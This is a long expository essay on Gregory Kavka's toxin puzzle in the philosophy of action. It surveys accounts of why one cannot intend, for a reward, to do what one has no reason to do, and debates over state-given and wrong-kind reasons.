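# Kavka's toxin puzzle and the gap between reasons to intend and reasons to act

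## The toxin offer and the reasoning that seems to defeat it

The toxin puzzle is a thought experiment in the philosophy of action. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, published it in a four-page article in 1983, after earlier work on nuclear deterrence. In it, a person has an excellent reason to intend to do something but no reason to do it. Most philosophers who have written about the puzzle think that an ordinary rational person could not form the intention, even for a million dollars, though they disagree about why. A minority think that such a person could form the intention and should then carry it out.

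### The offer

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes an eccentric billionaire who sets a vial of toxin in front of you. Drinking it would make you painfully ill for a day, but it wouldn't threaten your life or have lasting effects. The billionaire offers you a million dollars, to be paid in the morning, if at midnight you intend to drink the toxin the following afternoon.

A brain scanner will detect whether you have the intention, and you have no doubt that it works, so pretending is useless. If you have the intention, the money will reach your account hours before the time for drinking, and nothing you do in the afternoon can change whether you received it. Once the money has arrived, you are free to change your mind and not drink the toxin.

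At first the million dollars looks easy to earn. People form intentions many times a day, and drinking from a vial is well within your power. Kavka notes that dread of the toxin is not the obstacle, since you would happily put up with a day's illness for that much money.

### Intentions and reasons

To intend to do something later is to be settled now on doing it. Wanting or predicting that you will do it is not enough. Someone can want to leave a job for years without ever being settled on leaving, and I may predict that I will lose my temper at a family dinner without intending to. The most developed account is Michael Bratman's, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) summarises. For Bratman, intentions control conduct, people tend to keep them without reconsidering, and they serve as starting points for further planning. A woman who intends to catch the early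 train on Friday sets an alarm and does not ask herself each evening whether to go. Someone who intended at midnight to drink the toxin would likewise have stopped treating the matter as open, and might cancel her plans for the following evening.

The word "reason" has two uses that matter here. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act or an attitude. A motivating reason is what moves someone, whether or not it justifies anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for her to introduce it, and may also be her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which does not count in favour of her doing so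 as a minister.

In the toxin case, the million dollars counts in favour of intending to drink, but nothing counts in favour of drinking, and the illness counts against it. Below, "reason" on its own means a normative reason.

### What drinking costs

Kavka puts no price on the illness. Suppose that you would pay $10,000 to avoid it. There are then four possible outcomes:

| | Drink in the afternoon | Do not drink |
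|---|---|---|
| Intend at midnight | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Do not intend at midnight | −$10,000 | $0 |

By the afternoon, the million is either in your bank account or not, and drinking the toxin cannot change that. If it is there, drinking leaves you with $990,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, drinking leaves you $10,000 down instead of even. Not drinking is better by $10,000 in both cases, so you can decide without checking your balance. The size of the prize makes no difference, because for any prize M and illness cost T, not drinking is better by T in both cases.

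Comparing the columns, by contrast, favors intending to drink. You are a million dollars better off if you intended at midnight to drink, whatever you do in the afternoon, and intending and then drinking leaves you $990,000 better off than doing neither.

This advantage does not depend on a perfect scanner. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, replaces it with a fallible lie detector and assumes that anyone who intends to drink will drink. Let p be the chance that the detector accepts a truthful statement as truthful. Someone who intends to drink and truthfully says so can expect pM − T, while someone who truthfully denies the intention can expect (1 − p)M. With the values above, intending is the better bet once p passes 50.5 per cent. But Wapner thinks a rational person cannot follow this recommendation, because they know in advance that they will have no reason to drink when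 the day comes. Wapner also points out that existing lie detection is good enough for a real experiment but knew of nobody who had run one, and the debate has relied on arguments and imagined cases.

### Planning to change your mind

In the best outcome, at the top right of the table, you intend tonight to drink the toxin, collect the money, and then change your mind. Kavka's character thinks of this almost at once. The plan fails because a person who plans at midnight not to drink tomorrow has already decided not to drink, and the scanner will detect that. Kavka says that such a person at most intends to form the intention to drink.

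The billionaire expressly allows you to change your mind, and someone who sincerely intended at midnight to drink the toxin might wake up, see the money and decide not to. But you cannot make the change of mind part of your plan. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, reports that the philosopher David Gauthier replies to his critics that intending and then backing out is a possible sequence of events but not a course of action anyone could adopt.

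van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, obtain the same result in formal decision theory. They treat forming an intention as a move in a decision tree, alongside ordinary acts such as drinking, and they add a consistency rule: a plan that includes forming the intention to do something must also include doing it when the time comes. The plan with the highest payoff is to form the intention and not drink, which breaks the consistency rule. Forming the intention and drinking obeys that rule, but it pays $10,000 less than the maximum, so it breaks the rule that a rational agent picks the plan with the highest payoff. No plan satisfies both. The proof assumes an ideal agent with full information, and it leaves open which of the two rules should give way.

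### The exits that Kavka closes

If you cannot plan to back out, perhaps you can make sure that you go through with it. In Kavka's story, your son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests binding yourself tonight. You could promise to drink the toxin, and make the promise to someone who would never release you from it. You could sign a contract to give all your assets, including the million, to the political party you like least if you don't drink. Or you could hire a killer to shoot you unless you drink. Your daughter, a lawyer, then reads the small print and finds that the billionaire has excluded all such arrangements.

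Arrangements such as hiring a killer to shoot you if you don't drink would spoil the test, because they give you a reason to drink. Drinking the toxin would then be sensible, and intending to drink it would be no harder than intending to go to the dentist. You would win the money, but without showing whether a person can intend something without a reason to do it. Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, makes it an explicit condition of winning that at midnight you are convinced you will have no reason to drink the next day.

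Hypnosis spoils the test in a different way, because a hypnotist might implant the intention without giving you any reason, whereas the question is whether you can form it by thinking and deciding. Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, therefore distinguishes forming an intention through deliberation from acquiring one by a process that bypasses deliberation.

If you forgot that the money comes before the drinking, you could intend to drink by simple mistake, but we would learn nothing from that. Mele offers a subtler case of forgetting. Suppose you arrange tonight for the toxin to be in your tea tomorrow afternoon, and for yourself to have forgotten about it by then. At midnight you could intend to drink the toxin unwittingly with the tea, while being sure that you will have no reason to drink toxin. Mele accepts this as a real intention with no reason for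 the act behind it, and holds that only the ban on forgetting stops it from winning the prize. Mele is less persuaded by the idea of driving yourself mad. Even irrational people have reasons when they act intentionally, so becoming irrational would give you no particular ground for expecting to drink toxin.

That leaves promising yourself that you will drink. Kavka allows this but stipulates that it will not work on you. It could work on someone who took pride in never breaking a promise to himself, since keeping that record intact would give him a reason to drink, but you are not such a person. Rudy-Hiller notes that the case must also exclude masochists, for whom the suffering would itself be a reason to drink. Levy argues that for anyone else a self-promise is too weak a reason to drink, because its only purpose was to make you better off, and once you have the money, you are better off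 not drinking.

As midnight approaches, you look for evidence that drinking the toxin is necessary after all. You hope to find that earlier winners were exactly the people who drank, an idea Kavka borrows from Newcomb's problem, a related puzzle about a reliable predictor. But no such record exists, and you end up gritting your teeth and muttering that you will drink it.

### The argument in steps

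Levy reconstructs Kavka's reasoning as an argument in seven steps. Slightly reworded, they are:

1. Whether you have the million by tomorrow morning does not depend on what you do tomorrow afternoon.
2. So tomorrow afternoon you will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. You will have a substantial reason not to drink it, which is the pain.
4. Tonight you know all of this.
5. You cannot intend to do something when you rightly believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
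6. So you cannot form the intention tonight.
7. So you cannot win the money.

Most of the forbidden tricks would make one of these steps false. Side contracts and hired killers would falsify (2), a taste for pain would falsify (3), and forgetting would falsify (4). Because Kavka rules out these tricks, a critic can challenge only the inference from (1) to (2) or the general principle in (5).

Gauthier and Edward McClennen are the best-known critics of the inference. They concede that drinking will gain you nothing, but deny that a good reason must always point to some future gain. A promise made last week can be a reason to act today, and on this view so can an intention that it was rational to form, provided that circumstances have turned out as you expected. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier accepts something very close to (5): if you take yourself to be rational, you can form the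 intention only if you suppose that drinking will not be irrational. He then denies that drinking will be irrational, so on his view you can win the money, and you do drink. Levy calls this the Rationalist Solution and thinks it arguably the most popular way of resisting Kavka, but rejects it on the ground that the profit from having the intention does nothing to make the drinking rational.

Mele denies (5). Besides the tea drinker, Mele imagines Ted, who will swallow any toxin near him whether he means to or not, and who might therefore intend to drink without any reason for drinking. Mele replaces (5) with the weaker principle that you cannot intend to do something while convinced that you will not even try to do it. Rudy-Hiller also rejects (5), and replaces it with a principle about motivating reasons, on which you cannot intend an act if you believe you will have no motive that could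 explain your doing it intentionally.

Neither substitute helps an ordinary person like you get the money. You know that you will not try to drink the toxin tomorrow and that nothing will motivate you to. So Mele and Rudy-Hiller agree with Kavka that people like you fail, but reject his account of why.

Other philosophers locate the problem earlier, in tonight's deliberation. They argue that the money is not a genuine reason for the intention, because it is offered for being in a certain state of mind and has no bearing on whether to drink. *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle* (Semerani 2025) lists this among the explanations under discussion. This explanation keeps (6) but replaces (5) in the argument with a claim about which considerations can lead a person to an intention.

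Levy agrees that intending to drink the toxin would be rational, but points out that it begs the question to conclude that the intention must therefore be possible, because Kavka's case raises the issue of whether something can be rational to intend and yet impossible to intend.

### Kavka's two conclusions

Kavka first concludes that intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons to act. If an intention were an inner performance or a command you give yourself, you could form it at will when midnight came. The same would be true if intentions were decisions and decisions were fully under your control. But you cannot do this, or can do it only with extreme difficulty. By reasons to act, Kavka means features of the act, or of its possible consequences, that the agent values. The million dollars is not a reason to drink the toxin, because it is a consequence of intending to drink and not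 of drinking.

Kavka concludes that you cannot intend what you have no reason to do, "at least when you have substantial reasons not to act." The toxin case supports nothing stronger, because drinking the toxin causes a day of pain. It doesn't show whether you can intend a pointless act that you have no reason to avoid. Mele doubts that the case supports even the general claim about what intentions are based on, because so much of the difficulty comes from the billionaire's rules.

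Kavka also attributes the confusion over the case to people judging an intention both by its consequences and by whether the intended act would be rational. These judgments usually agree, but here they conflict. The agent must therefore give up the rational intention, the rational act, or some other part of their rationality, such as the correct belief that drinking is not needed to win the money.

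Kavka's second conclusion is that intentions, like beliefs, are only partly under the control of the will. Someone offered a million dollars to believe by midnight that the moon is hollow would have a strong incentive to believe it, but she couldn't do so just by deciding to, because the money is not evidence about the moon. In Kavka's view, reasons for acting constrain what people can intend, just as evidence constrains what they can believe. The billionaire's offer gives you no reason to drink the toxin.

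## Reasons given by the act and reasons given by having the intention

Philosophers have several names for a reason that, like the million dollars, favours an intention but not the intended act, and the names do not all apply to the same cases. It is too simple to say, as many have, that such a reason is always the wrong kind of basis for an intention.

### Parfit's distinction

The most widely used terms come from Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, who applies them to desires. Some reasons to have a desire are facts about its object, meaning whatever the person wants. Parfit calls these object-given. Other reasons are facts about having the desire, and these Parfit calls state-given. Reasons of either sort may concern what is good in itself or what has good effects. If a friend of yours is suffering, you might have all four kinds of reason to want the suffering to end:

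| | Good in itself | Good effects |
|---|---|---|
| Object-given | The end of the suffering would be good | Your friend could enjoy life again |
| State-given | Wanting it to end may be good | Your sympathy would comfort your friend |

The object of an intention is the intended act, so an object-given reason to intend to drink the toxin would be a reason to drink it, such as the fact that it would cure an illness. A state-given reason would be a benefit of having the intention that is no reason to drink. The million dollars is a state-given reason because it is an effect of having the intention.

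Parfit used the distinction to attack desire-based theories, which hold that all of a person's reasons for acting and wanting come from their desires. These theories cannot allow the reasons in the top left-hand cell, such as a reason to want the suffering to end for its own sake. That reason would have to come from the desire it supports, and having a desire cannot be a reason to have it.

### Other pairs of terms

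Christian Piller distinguishes content-related from attitude-related reasons. In *Content-Related and Attitude-Related Reasons for Preferences* (2006), Piller reports the established view that there are no attitude-related reasons for belief, but argues that there are such reasons for preferences. In *Kinds of Practical Reasons* (2006), Piller defends attitude-related reasons for practical reasoning more generally.

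*In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend* (Morauta 2010) defines a narrower pair of terms that applies only to intentions. An object-based reason to intend an act is a fact that is a reason both to intend the act and to do it. A state-based reason is a fact that is a reason to intend the act but not to do it. It need not be a benefit of having the intention. Morauta warns that these definitions differ from Parfit's and Piller's, and that it is unclear whether they classify reasons to intend in the same way.

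Joseph Raz instead distinguishes standard from non-standard reasons by how you can follow them. You can follow a standard reason directly, by forming the attitude for that reason, but a non-standard reason requires a roundabout method. Heuer's *Reasons to Intend* (2018) adopts Raz's terms and gives a case that shows how they differ from Parfit's.

Carl is on a diet, but when a friend gives him some chocolates, he goes on autopilot and eats them all. Carl had a reason to form the intention not to eat them, because forming it might have interrupted the autopilot. This is a benefit of having the intention, not a reason to leave the chocolates alone, which his diet already gives him. In Parfit's terms, Carl's reason is therefore state-given, like the million dollars. But Carl could easily have formed the intention for this reason, so in Raz's terms it is a standard reason, while the million dollars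 is a non-standard one.

Heuer points out that "state-given" is ambiguous. Some may use the term only for benefits of intending an act that nothing else favours, in which case Carl's reason would not be state-given. The rest of this discussion requires a wider sense, in which the term covers any benefit of having the intention that is not itself a reason for the act.

### Pascal and the demon

Philosophers also talk of the right and wrong kinds of reason for beliefs, desires, admiration and fear, as well as for intentions. The oldest example is Pascal's argument for believing in God. Anselm had offered what he took to be proof that God exists, whereas Pascal argued that people should believe because believers can expect eternal bliss. Pascal saw that nobody can believe in God simply because belief would be rewarded, so he recommended going to mass and acting like a believer until belief came.

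In *Primary and Secondary Reasons*, Persson (2007) pairs Pascal's argument with an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A demon threatens you with severe pain unless you desire a saucer of mud. You have an excellent reason to want to have this desire, but the mud is no more desirable than before. The demon might instead demand that you admire him. Admiring him would spare you the pain, but the threat does not make him admirable.

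The phrase "wrong kind of reason" comes from a debate about cases like these. Some philosophers define a valuable thing as one that we have reason to desire, admire or otherwise favour. If the demon's threat is a reason to desire the mud, their definition implies that the mud is valuable, which is absurd, so they need to exclude the threat as a reason of the wrong kind. Persson argues that the threat is strictly a reason to want the desire. By the same reasoning, the million dollars would be a reason to want to intend to drink the toxin.

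### Four marks

Calling the toxin puzzle, Pascal's wager and the demon case examples of one phenomenon requires an account of what they have in common. Mark Schroeder, a philosopher at the University of Southern California, offers one in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons* (2012), which identifies four marks that distinguish the right kind of reason from the wrong kind.

People find it much easier to form an attitude for a reason of the right kind. Someone convinced by Anselm's argument that God exists can simply believe it, whereas someone convinced by Pascal's argument that believing is in their interest still has to find a way to believe. The toxin case is similar. If the billionaire paid you for drinking the toxin, you would form the intention at once, but when the payment is for intending, you try and fail. Schroeder claims only that forming an attitude for the wrong kind of reason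 is harder, because it is controversial whether it is impossible. Heuer thinks difficulty is the wrong test, since an unwelcome belief can be hard to form even on overwhelming evidence, and asks instead whether a person can follow the reason directly.

**Bearing on rationality.** Right-kind reasons affect whether a belief is rational as a belief, or an intention as an intention. Pascal's reward does not make believing in God more rational in this sense, though Schroeder leaves open whether it does in some broader sense. Similarly, the million dollars does not seem to make it rational to form the intention to drink, or to make someone who already has the intention more rational in having it. Gauthier and his allies would dispute this claim about the toxin case.

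**Bearing on correctness.** A belief is correct if it is true, so evidence bears on its correctness in a way that rewards for believing it do not. Whether a reason bears on correctness is harder to judge in the toxin puzzle, because philosophers disagree about what makes an intention correct. If an intention is correct when the intended act is worth doing, the million dollars has no bearing on whether the intention to drink the toxin is correct, though it might on another standard.

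Paying someone to intend something feels similar to paying someone to believe something, or threatening someone to get them to admire you. Schroeder calls this similarity a shared "flavor", and the toxin case clearly has it. But Schroeder concedes that the flavor may be only an impression that the cases belong together, and Heuer drops it.

The marks do not always occur together. In an earlier example of Schroeder's, an offer of ten dollars to twist a rope in some odd way does not make that the correct way to tie a knot, and the offer feels like a wrong-kind reason. Yet anyone can twist the rope for the ten dollars, and doing so may be perfectly rational. Schroeder's 2012 argument therefore relies mainly on motivation and rationality.

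### The orthodox theory

The most common explanation of the marks uses Parfit's distinction and holds that right-kind reasons are object-given and wrong-kind reasons are state-given. For intentions, Schroeder states, this means that something is a right-kind reason bearing on intending to do A if and only if it bears on whether to do A. For beliefs, something is a right-kind reason bearing on believing a proposition if and only if it is evidence for or against that proposition.

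Defenders of the theory would like to derive both claims from a single formula, usually that right-kind reasons "bear on the object" of the attitude. But a belief and an intention can have the same object. You can want to go to the beach, and you can want Jack to go. Linguists assume that "want" means the same thing in both cases, so that wanting to go is wanting yourself to go. "Intend" works the same way, since you can intend to go or intend Jack to go. This suggests that the object of your intention is the proposition that you go to the beach, which you can also believe.

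Suppose you have ended up at the beach every Sunday this summer. This is evidence that you will go next Sunday, so it bears on the proposition, but it is not a right-kind reason to intend to go. Similarly, Mele's Ted, who swallows any toxin near him, has excellent evidence that he will drink the toxin but no reason to drink it. Conversely, warm water is a reason to go to the beach, but that does not make it a right-kind reason to believe that you will. A right-kind reason must therefore bear on the attitude's object in the right way, which differs between belief and intention. The same problem arises for hoping, fearing and any other attitudes that can share an object. Schroeder doubts that anyone has a satisfactory general formula, and so argues directly against the two exact claims.

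Heuer rejects one half of the claim about intentions, that every reason bearing on whether to do something is also a right-kind reason bearing on whether to intend it. You have a conclusive reason not to kill anyone, but you have probably never formed an intention about it, and that isn't irrational. You may have a reason to do something spontaneously, but an intention to be spontaneous would defeat itself. Heuer argues that if these were also reasons to intend, a person who knew about them and formed no intention would be failing to respond to a reason, and would to that extent be irrational.

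The spontaneity example is the more convincing of the two. A defender of the orthodox theory could say of the killing example that you do have a reason to intend not to kill, but one that matters so little that ignoring it does no harm. In any case, Heuer's objection doesn't affect the toxin puzzle, because there is no reason to drink the toxin.

### A reason to form no intention yet

Schroeder disputes the other half of the claim, that nothing else is a right-kind reason bearing on an intention. Suppose you are deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. You would enjoy the Pacific coast on the way, but you would probably get stuck in traffic, and the trip is worth it only if your brother is in town. You think he probably isn't, so if you had to decide now, you would stay at home. But he will call this afternoon to tell you whether he is, and nothing you need to do before then depends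 on your plans. Schroeder thinks the only rational course is to wait, intending neither to go nor to stay.

Your brother's upcoming call is a reason against forming either intention now. You can easily and rationally hold off for this reason, which marks it as a reason of the right kind. But the call has no bearing on whether to drive to Los Angeles. It matters because being undecided has a benefit: you can still use what your brother tells you. So the reason is both state-given and of the right kind, and on the orthodox theory there are no such reasons.

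For contrast, Schroeder imagines that you are offered a thousand dollars to stay undecided about whether to wear clothes to your lecture at Oxford tomorrow until half an hour before it starts. You would find that very difficult, and the money would not make it any less rational to intend to wear clothes. So reasons against having an intention, like reasons for having one, can be of the right or the wrong kind.

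Defenders of the orthodox theory overlooked this because you can only go to Los Angeles or not go, but you can intend to go, intend not to go, or have neither intention. You could also form a conditional intention to go if your brother is there, as Schroeder accepts, but the call would still count against an unconditional intention to stay at home.

Belief works in a similar way. If a doctor has biopsied a suspicious spot on your skin, the fact that the results will arrive soon is a good reason not to conclude yet that the spot is harmless, but it is not evidence either way.

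None of this shows that the million dollars is a right-kind reason. The toxin puzzle concerns a reason to form an intention, and it supports at most the weaker principle that a right-kind reason to intend to do A must be a reason to do A. The Los Angeles case is not a counterexample to this principle, because the call is a reason to have no intention.

Schroeder also tries to refute the weaker principle by adding to the example that your wife needs to know, before your brother calls, whether she can have the car tomorrow. She will be fine either way, provided she can plan. You may then have a right-kind reason to intend now to stay at home, even though her need to plan favours neither going nor staying. Once you have told her and she has made plans for the car, it would be irrational to go, even if your brother turned out to be in town.

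This argument is less convincing. Your wife's plans will give you a new reason to stay at home, much as the side contracts that the billionaire forbids would give you a reason to drink. A defender of the weaker principle can say that your intention is based partly on the reasons you expect to have for staying. By contrast, if someone merely paid you a thousand dollars to decide now, and you were 80 per cent sure that your brother would tell you he was in town, you would be 80 per cent sure of having to change your mind. Schroeder compares that payment to the billionaire's offer.

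### Replies to Schroeder

Some philosophers reply that staying undecided is a separate attitude, which they call withholding. If withholding has an object, perhaps your brother's call bears on that object, and the orthodox theory still holds. Schroeder asks what the object could be. If it is the intention you are withholding, a thousand dollars for lacking that intention seems to bear on it more directly than the call does, but the theory needs the opposite.

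Schroeder also considers a version in which the trip never crosses your mind, so you aren't withholding anything, and your brother is likely enough to be in town to justify the drive. It would be rational to intend to go if you expected no further news, but not if you expected a call, so the expected call counts against the intention itself.

Another reply divides deliberation into two stages, one about whether to make up your mind and one about which conclusion to reach. Heuer reports that Nishi Shah and Matthew Silverstein have made a proposal of this sort, and she reaches a similar view by thinking about reasons. Suppose you are considering a trip to the theatre in London, and the friend who would put you up needs to know today whether you are coming. Heuer says this is a reason to decide today, but not a reason to intend to go or to intend not to go.

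Heuer seems right about the friend, and the point limits what Schroeder's examples can show about reasons for a particular intention. But Schroeder notes that even if there are two stages, waiting for your brother's call still differs from waiting because someone is paying you. The orthodox theory cannot explain this difference, because not making up your mind has no object.

A defender could also deny that the call is a reason against intending. On this view, having no intention is the default, you need sufficient reasons to depart from it, and the coming call raises the standard for sufficiency. Schroeder objects that this leaves sufficiency unexplained, and that the defender would still have to explain why a phone call raises the standard and a thousand dollars does not, which is the original problem. On Schroeder's own account, reasons for an option are sufficient when they are at least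 as good as the reasons for each alternative, and having no intention is one of the alternatives.

### Which benefits are the right kind

Schroeder explains why some benefits of having or lacking an intention give rise to right-kind reasons while the million dollars does not. His explanation starts from a view of intentions close to Bratman's, on which their role is to close off deliberation so that people can coordinate their actions over time and decide when they have time to think. Right-kind reasons come from benefits and drawbacks tied to this role. Deciding early about Los Angeles has a drawback because the intention would stop you from taking your brother's news into account. If the intention left the question open, deciding early would do no harm. But if someone is paying you to stay undecided, you lose the money as soon as you form an intention, whether or not it closes off anything.

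Ordinary reasons for acting also fit this proposal. Intentions normally lead to action, so whenever you have a reason to do something, intending to do it has a benefit. Schroeder concludes that even the standard examples of object-given reasons can count as state-given. Carl's reason is also of the right kind, because the intention would help him only by controlling what he eats, whereas you would get the million dollars whether or not your intention led you to drink.

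Schroeder does not claim to have a complete theory, and mentions a complicating case in which someone pays you for not having an intention that plays its ordinary role. The payment depends on the role, but it still looks like a wrong-kind reason. The billionaire could similarly change the offer, paying only if your intention to drink also stops you from thinking about the matter for the rest of the night. That would hardly make the money easier to win. Schroeder would need to distinguish the benefits an intention produces by playing its ordinary role from rewards someone offers for its playing that role, and has not yet explained how.

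Parfit's distinction still holds as an account of where reasons come from, but the assumption that every state-given reason is of the wrong kind fails. Schroeder considers a quick argument against desire-based theories, describing it as loosely inspired by Parfit. It claims that such theories can supply only state-given reasons for desires, and so cannot allow that any desire is rational or irrational. This doesn't follow if state-given reasons can be of the right kind, although Parfit's complaint about the missing top left-hand cell would need a separate answer.

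Carl's reason is also state-given, so calling the million dollars state-given does not explain why you cannot form the intention for its sake. Heuer's explanation is that you can follow a reason to intend directly only if you also have some reason to do the intended act. Carl's diet gives him such a reason, but you have no reason to drink the toxin. This differs from Schroeder's suggestion about the role of intentions, and another of Heuer's examples distinguishes the two explanations.

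Paul is nervous about taking a date to the cinema tomorrow, and he would feel calmer tonight if his friend Ellie intended to come too. Her being there would not help him. If Ellie has no interest in the film, she cannot form the intention just to calm Paul, much as in the toxin case. But if she would quite like to see the film, though not enough to make time for it otherwise, Heuer thinks she could decide to go because her intending to go would calm him. Paul's relief would not depend on whether her intention led her to the cinema, so Schroeder's proposal seems to make it a wrong-kind reason in both versions. If Heuer is right about Ellie, a benefit unconnected to the role of intentions can still lead someone to form one, provided there is already some other reason for the act.

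## Whether a reward for intending is a reason to intend

Schroeder and Heuer treat the million dollars as a reason to intend to drink the toxin, though one you cannot use in the ordinary way. Other philosophers deny that it is a reason to intend and treat it as a reason for something else, such as wanting to have the intention.

### A reason to want the intention

Parfit suggested that the usefulness of having a desire is better described as a reason to want the desire and to try to get it than as a reason for the desire itself. Persson takes the same view of the demon's threat and applies it to the toxin.

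Persson tests which attitude a reason supports by asking which one you could adopt directly, as the conclusion of reasoning, because you think the reason justifies it. In Pascal's case, the promise of eternal bliss leads directly to a desire to believe in God, not to the belief. Similarly, if you want the million dollars and know that intending to drink the toxin would bring it, you end up wishing that you intended to drink. You would need help to form the intention itself, perhaps from a hypnotist who deceived you into thinking the billionaire pays only after you drink. Persson adds that you could intend tonight to make yourself take the toxin tomorrow by hiring the hypnotist, although you could not intend tonight to take it.

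Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen ask why the value of an attitude shouldn't be a reason to have it, when the value of an act is a reason to do it. Persson replies that people can act at will but cannot desire or believe at will. If every reason to want an attitude were also a reason for the attitude, a demon with a frightening enough threat could make you desire a saucer of mud immediately, without your having to look for anything attractive about it.

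This reply is persuasive about desires and beliefs, but less clearly so about intentions, because people often form intentions by deciding, and deciding seems to be something they do. Clarke (2007), in *Commanding Intentions and Prize-Winning Decisions*, holds that deciding is an action. If so, a benefit of deciding could be a reason to decide, just as a benefit of walking is a reason to walk. McHugh and Way, in *All Reasons are Fundamentally for Attitudes*, are inclined to disagree, because they think nobody can intentionally decide on a particular course of action.

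### Settling whether to drink

In *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, Hieronymi (2005) argues that the sceptics' conclusion needs more support. Many philosophers define a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of an act or attitude. On that definition, the million dollars is a reason to intend to drink the toxin, just as the benefits of a lecture are a reason to attend it. Sceptics who reply that the money doesn't "really" justify the intention still have to explain why.

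Hieronymi therefore proposes redefining a reason as a consideration that bears on a question. Suppose a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly that the butler committed the murder, and you are a terrible liar. You may be convinced that believing in the butler's guilt would save your life. This shows that the belief would be good to have, but leaves open whether he did it. If evidence had convinced you of his guilt, you would have settled the question of whether he did it, and you would thereby believe that he did.

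Hieronymi thinks that intentions work in the same way, because to settle the question whether to do something is to intend to do it. She calls considerations that bear on this question constitutive reasons for the intention, and calls any others extrinsic. Applied to the toxin, the argument runs as follows:

1. To intend to drink the toxin is to have settled that you will drink it.
2. The million dollars bears on whether the intention would be good to have, and has no bearing on whether to drink.
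3. So, however convincing you find the million dollars, all it can settle is that the intention would be good to have.
4. So you can be fully convinced by the offer and still not intend to drink.

If you intend to do something, others can fairly ask why you are going to do it. If you intended to drink the toxin, "because I was paid for intending to" would not answer that question.

Hieronymi allows that the value of an intention can sometimes be a reason to act. She imagines a scientist with a reliable intention detector who asks you to intend to drink a glass of water. You decide to drink it, and do, because deciding will give the scientist the intention she wants to study, and Hieronymi accepts this as a reason to drink. She holds that the toxin case is different but doesn't say why. The only clear difference is that water is harmless. If the scientist has her reading as soon as you decide,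 drinking the water does nothing more for her, just as drinking the toxin earns you no more money.

Nishi Shah reaches a similar conclusion by considering how people deliberate, and Rudy-Hiller calls both views the "Right Kind of Reasons" account. As Heuer explains Shah's view, you can settle whether to intend to do something only by settling whether to do it. Shah explains this by saying that the concept of intention, when people use it in deliberation, carries a standard of correctness, and only reasons for the act are relevant to meeting it. Heuer objects that people can violate standards. A standard might explain why you shouldn't form an intention for the money, but Shah set out to explain why you can't. There can also sometimes be good reasons to violate a standard. Hieronymi's argument avoids this objection because, on her account, someone who finds the offer convincing has answered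 a different question rather than violated a standard.

### The Explanatory Argument

Morauta suspects that much of the unease about state-given reasons comes from an argument that nobody had written down. He calls it the Explanatory Argument and sets it out in order to reject it. It connects the reasons that count in favour of an intention with the reasons that actually motivate one:

1. If a fact is a reason for you to intend an act, then it could be a reason for which you intend it.
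2. If a fact is not a reason for you to do an act, then it could not be a reason for which you intend it.
3. So, if a fact is not a reason for you to do an act, it is not a reason for you to intend it.
4. So there are no state-given reasons to intend.

The million dollars is not a reason to drink the toxin. By premise 2, you therefore could not intend to drink because of it, so by premise 1, it is not a reason to intend to drink. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Morauta leaves open whether "could" means psychologically possible or conceptually possible.

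Bernard Williams defended the claim that a reason to do something must be one you could act on, and Premise 1 extends this claim to intentions. McHugh and Way accept a general version of the premise because they think the point of reasons is to guide people, and a reason you cannot respond to cannot guide you. Morauta raises doubts about the premise with three examples.

Mary cannot do anything she believes would be fun. She would enjoy tonight's concert, and enjoying herself would be good for her, so the fun seems to be a reason for her to go and to intend to go. But she could never go, or intend to go, for that reason. Will loves surprise parties, and one is waiting for him next door. That seems to be a reason for him to go next door, but he cannot go for that reason, because if he knew about the party, it would no longer be a surprise. Jill is often short of money, and Rose lends money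 to her friends. This is a reason for Jill to be friends with Rose, but if she spent time with Rose for that reason, they wouldn't really be friends.

Morauta admits that the example of Jill is hard to extend to intentions, since she might intend, for the sake of the loans, to become a true friend to Rose. Will's case is a stronger objection to premise 1, but he cannot respond to his reason because he cannot know about it, whereas in the toxin case you know everything about the billionaire's offer and still cannot respond. Mary is a closer parallel, since her trouble begins when she recognises the fun. But a defender of premise 1 could attribute her inability to a personal quirk and restrict the premise to people without such quirks. Almost everyone would be stuck in the toxin case, so this restriction would not make the million dollars a reason to intend.

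Morauta does not rely on these examples, because he thinks premise 2 is clearly false. Erica is in a pub on a Tuesday with a beer in front of her. She mistakenly thinks that its being Tuesday is a reason to drink the beer, and she intends to drink it for that reason.

The obvious repair is to say that a fact could not be a reason for which you intend an act if you *believe* it is no reason to do the act. The repaired argument no longer rules out all state-given reasons, since it applies only to people who know that the benefit of intending is no reason to act. But you know this about the million dollars, so the repaired premise is the one that matters for the toxin puzzle. Morauta rejects it too, because of some everyday cases.

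### Deciding in order to get on with something else

Claire cannot choose between seeing a film tonight and having dinner at home with friends. The pros and cons are evenly balanced, and her indecision is distracting her from her work. She knows from experience that once she decides, she will stop thinking about it. Morauta says Claire could surely decide to see the film partly because deciding would clear her mind, while recognising that a clear mind this afternoon is no reason to see the film tonight.

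Deciding to stay at home would also clear Claire's mind, so a sceptic can say that she has a reason to make a decision but no reason to make this one. Heuer gave a similar reply to Schroeder's cases of postponed decision. Clarke sets such reasons aside from the start and gives an example to which the reply does not apply.

Ann is distracted by wondering whether to attend a meeting this afternoon. She dislikes such meetings but is very curious about who will say what at this one, and she has no better reason to go than to stay away. If she decides to go, she will forget about the meeting until it starts. If she decides not to go, she may spend the day wondering what she is going to miss. Deciding to go would therefore help her work, which gives her a reason to decide to go rather than to decide to stay away. But it gives her no reason to attend because, as in the toxin case, the benefit comes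 before the act, and she will already have done the work or not by the time the meeting begins.

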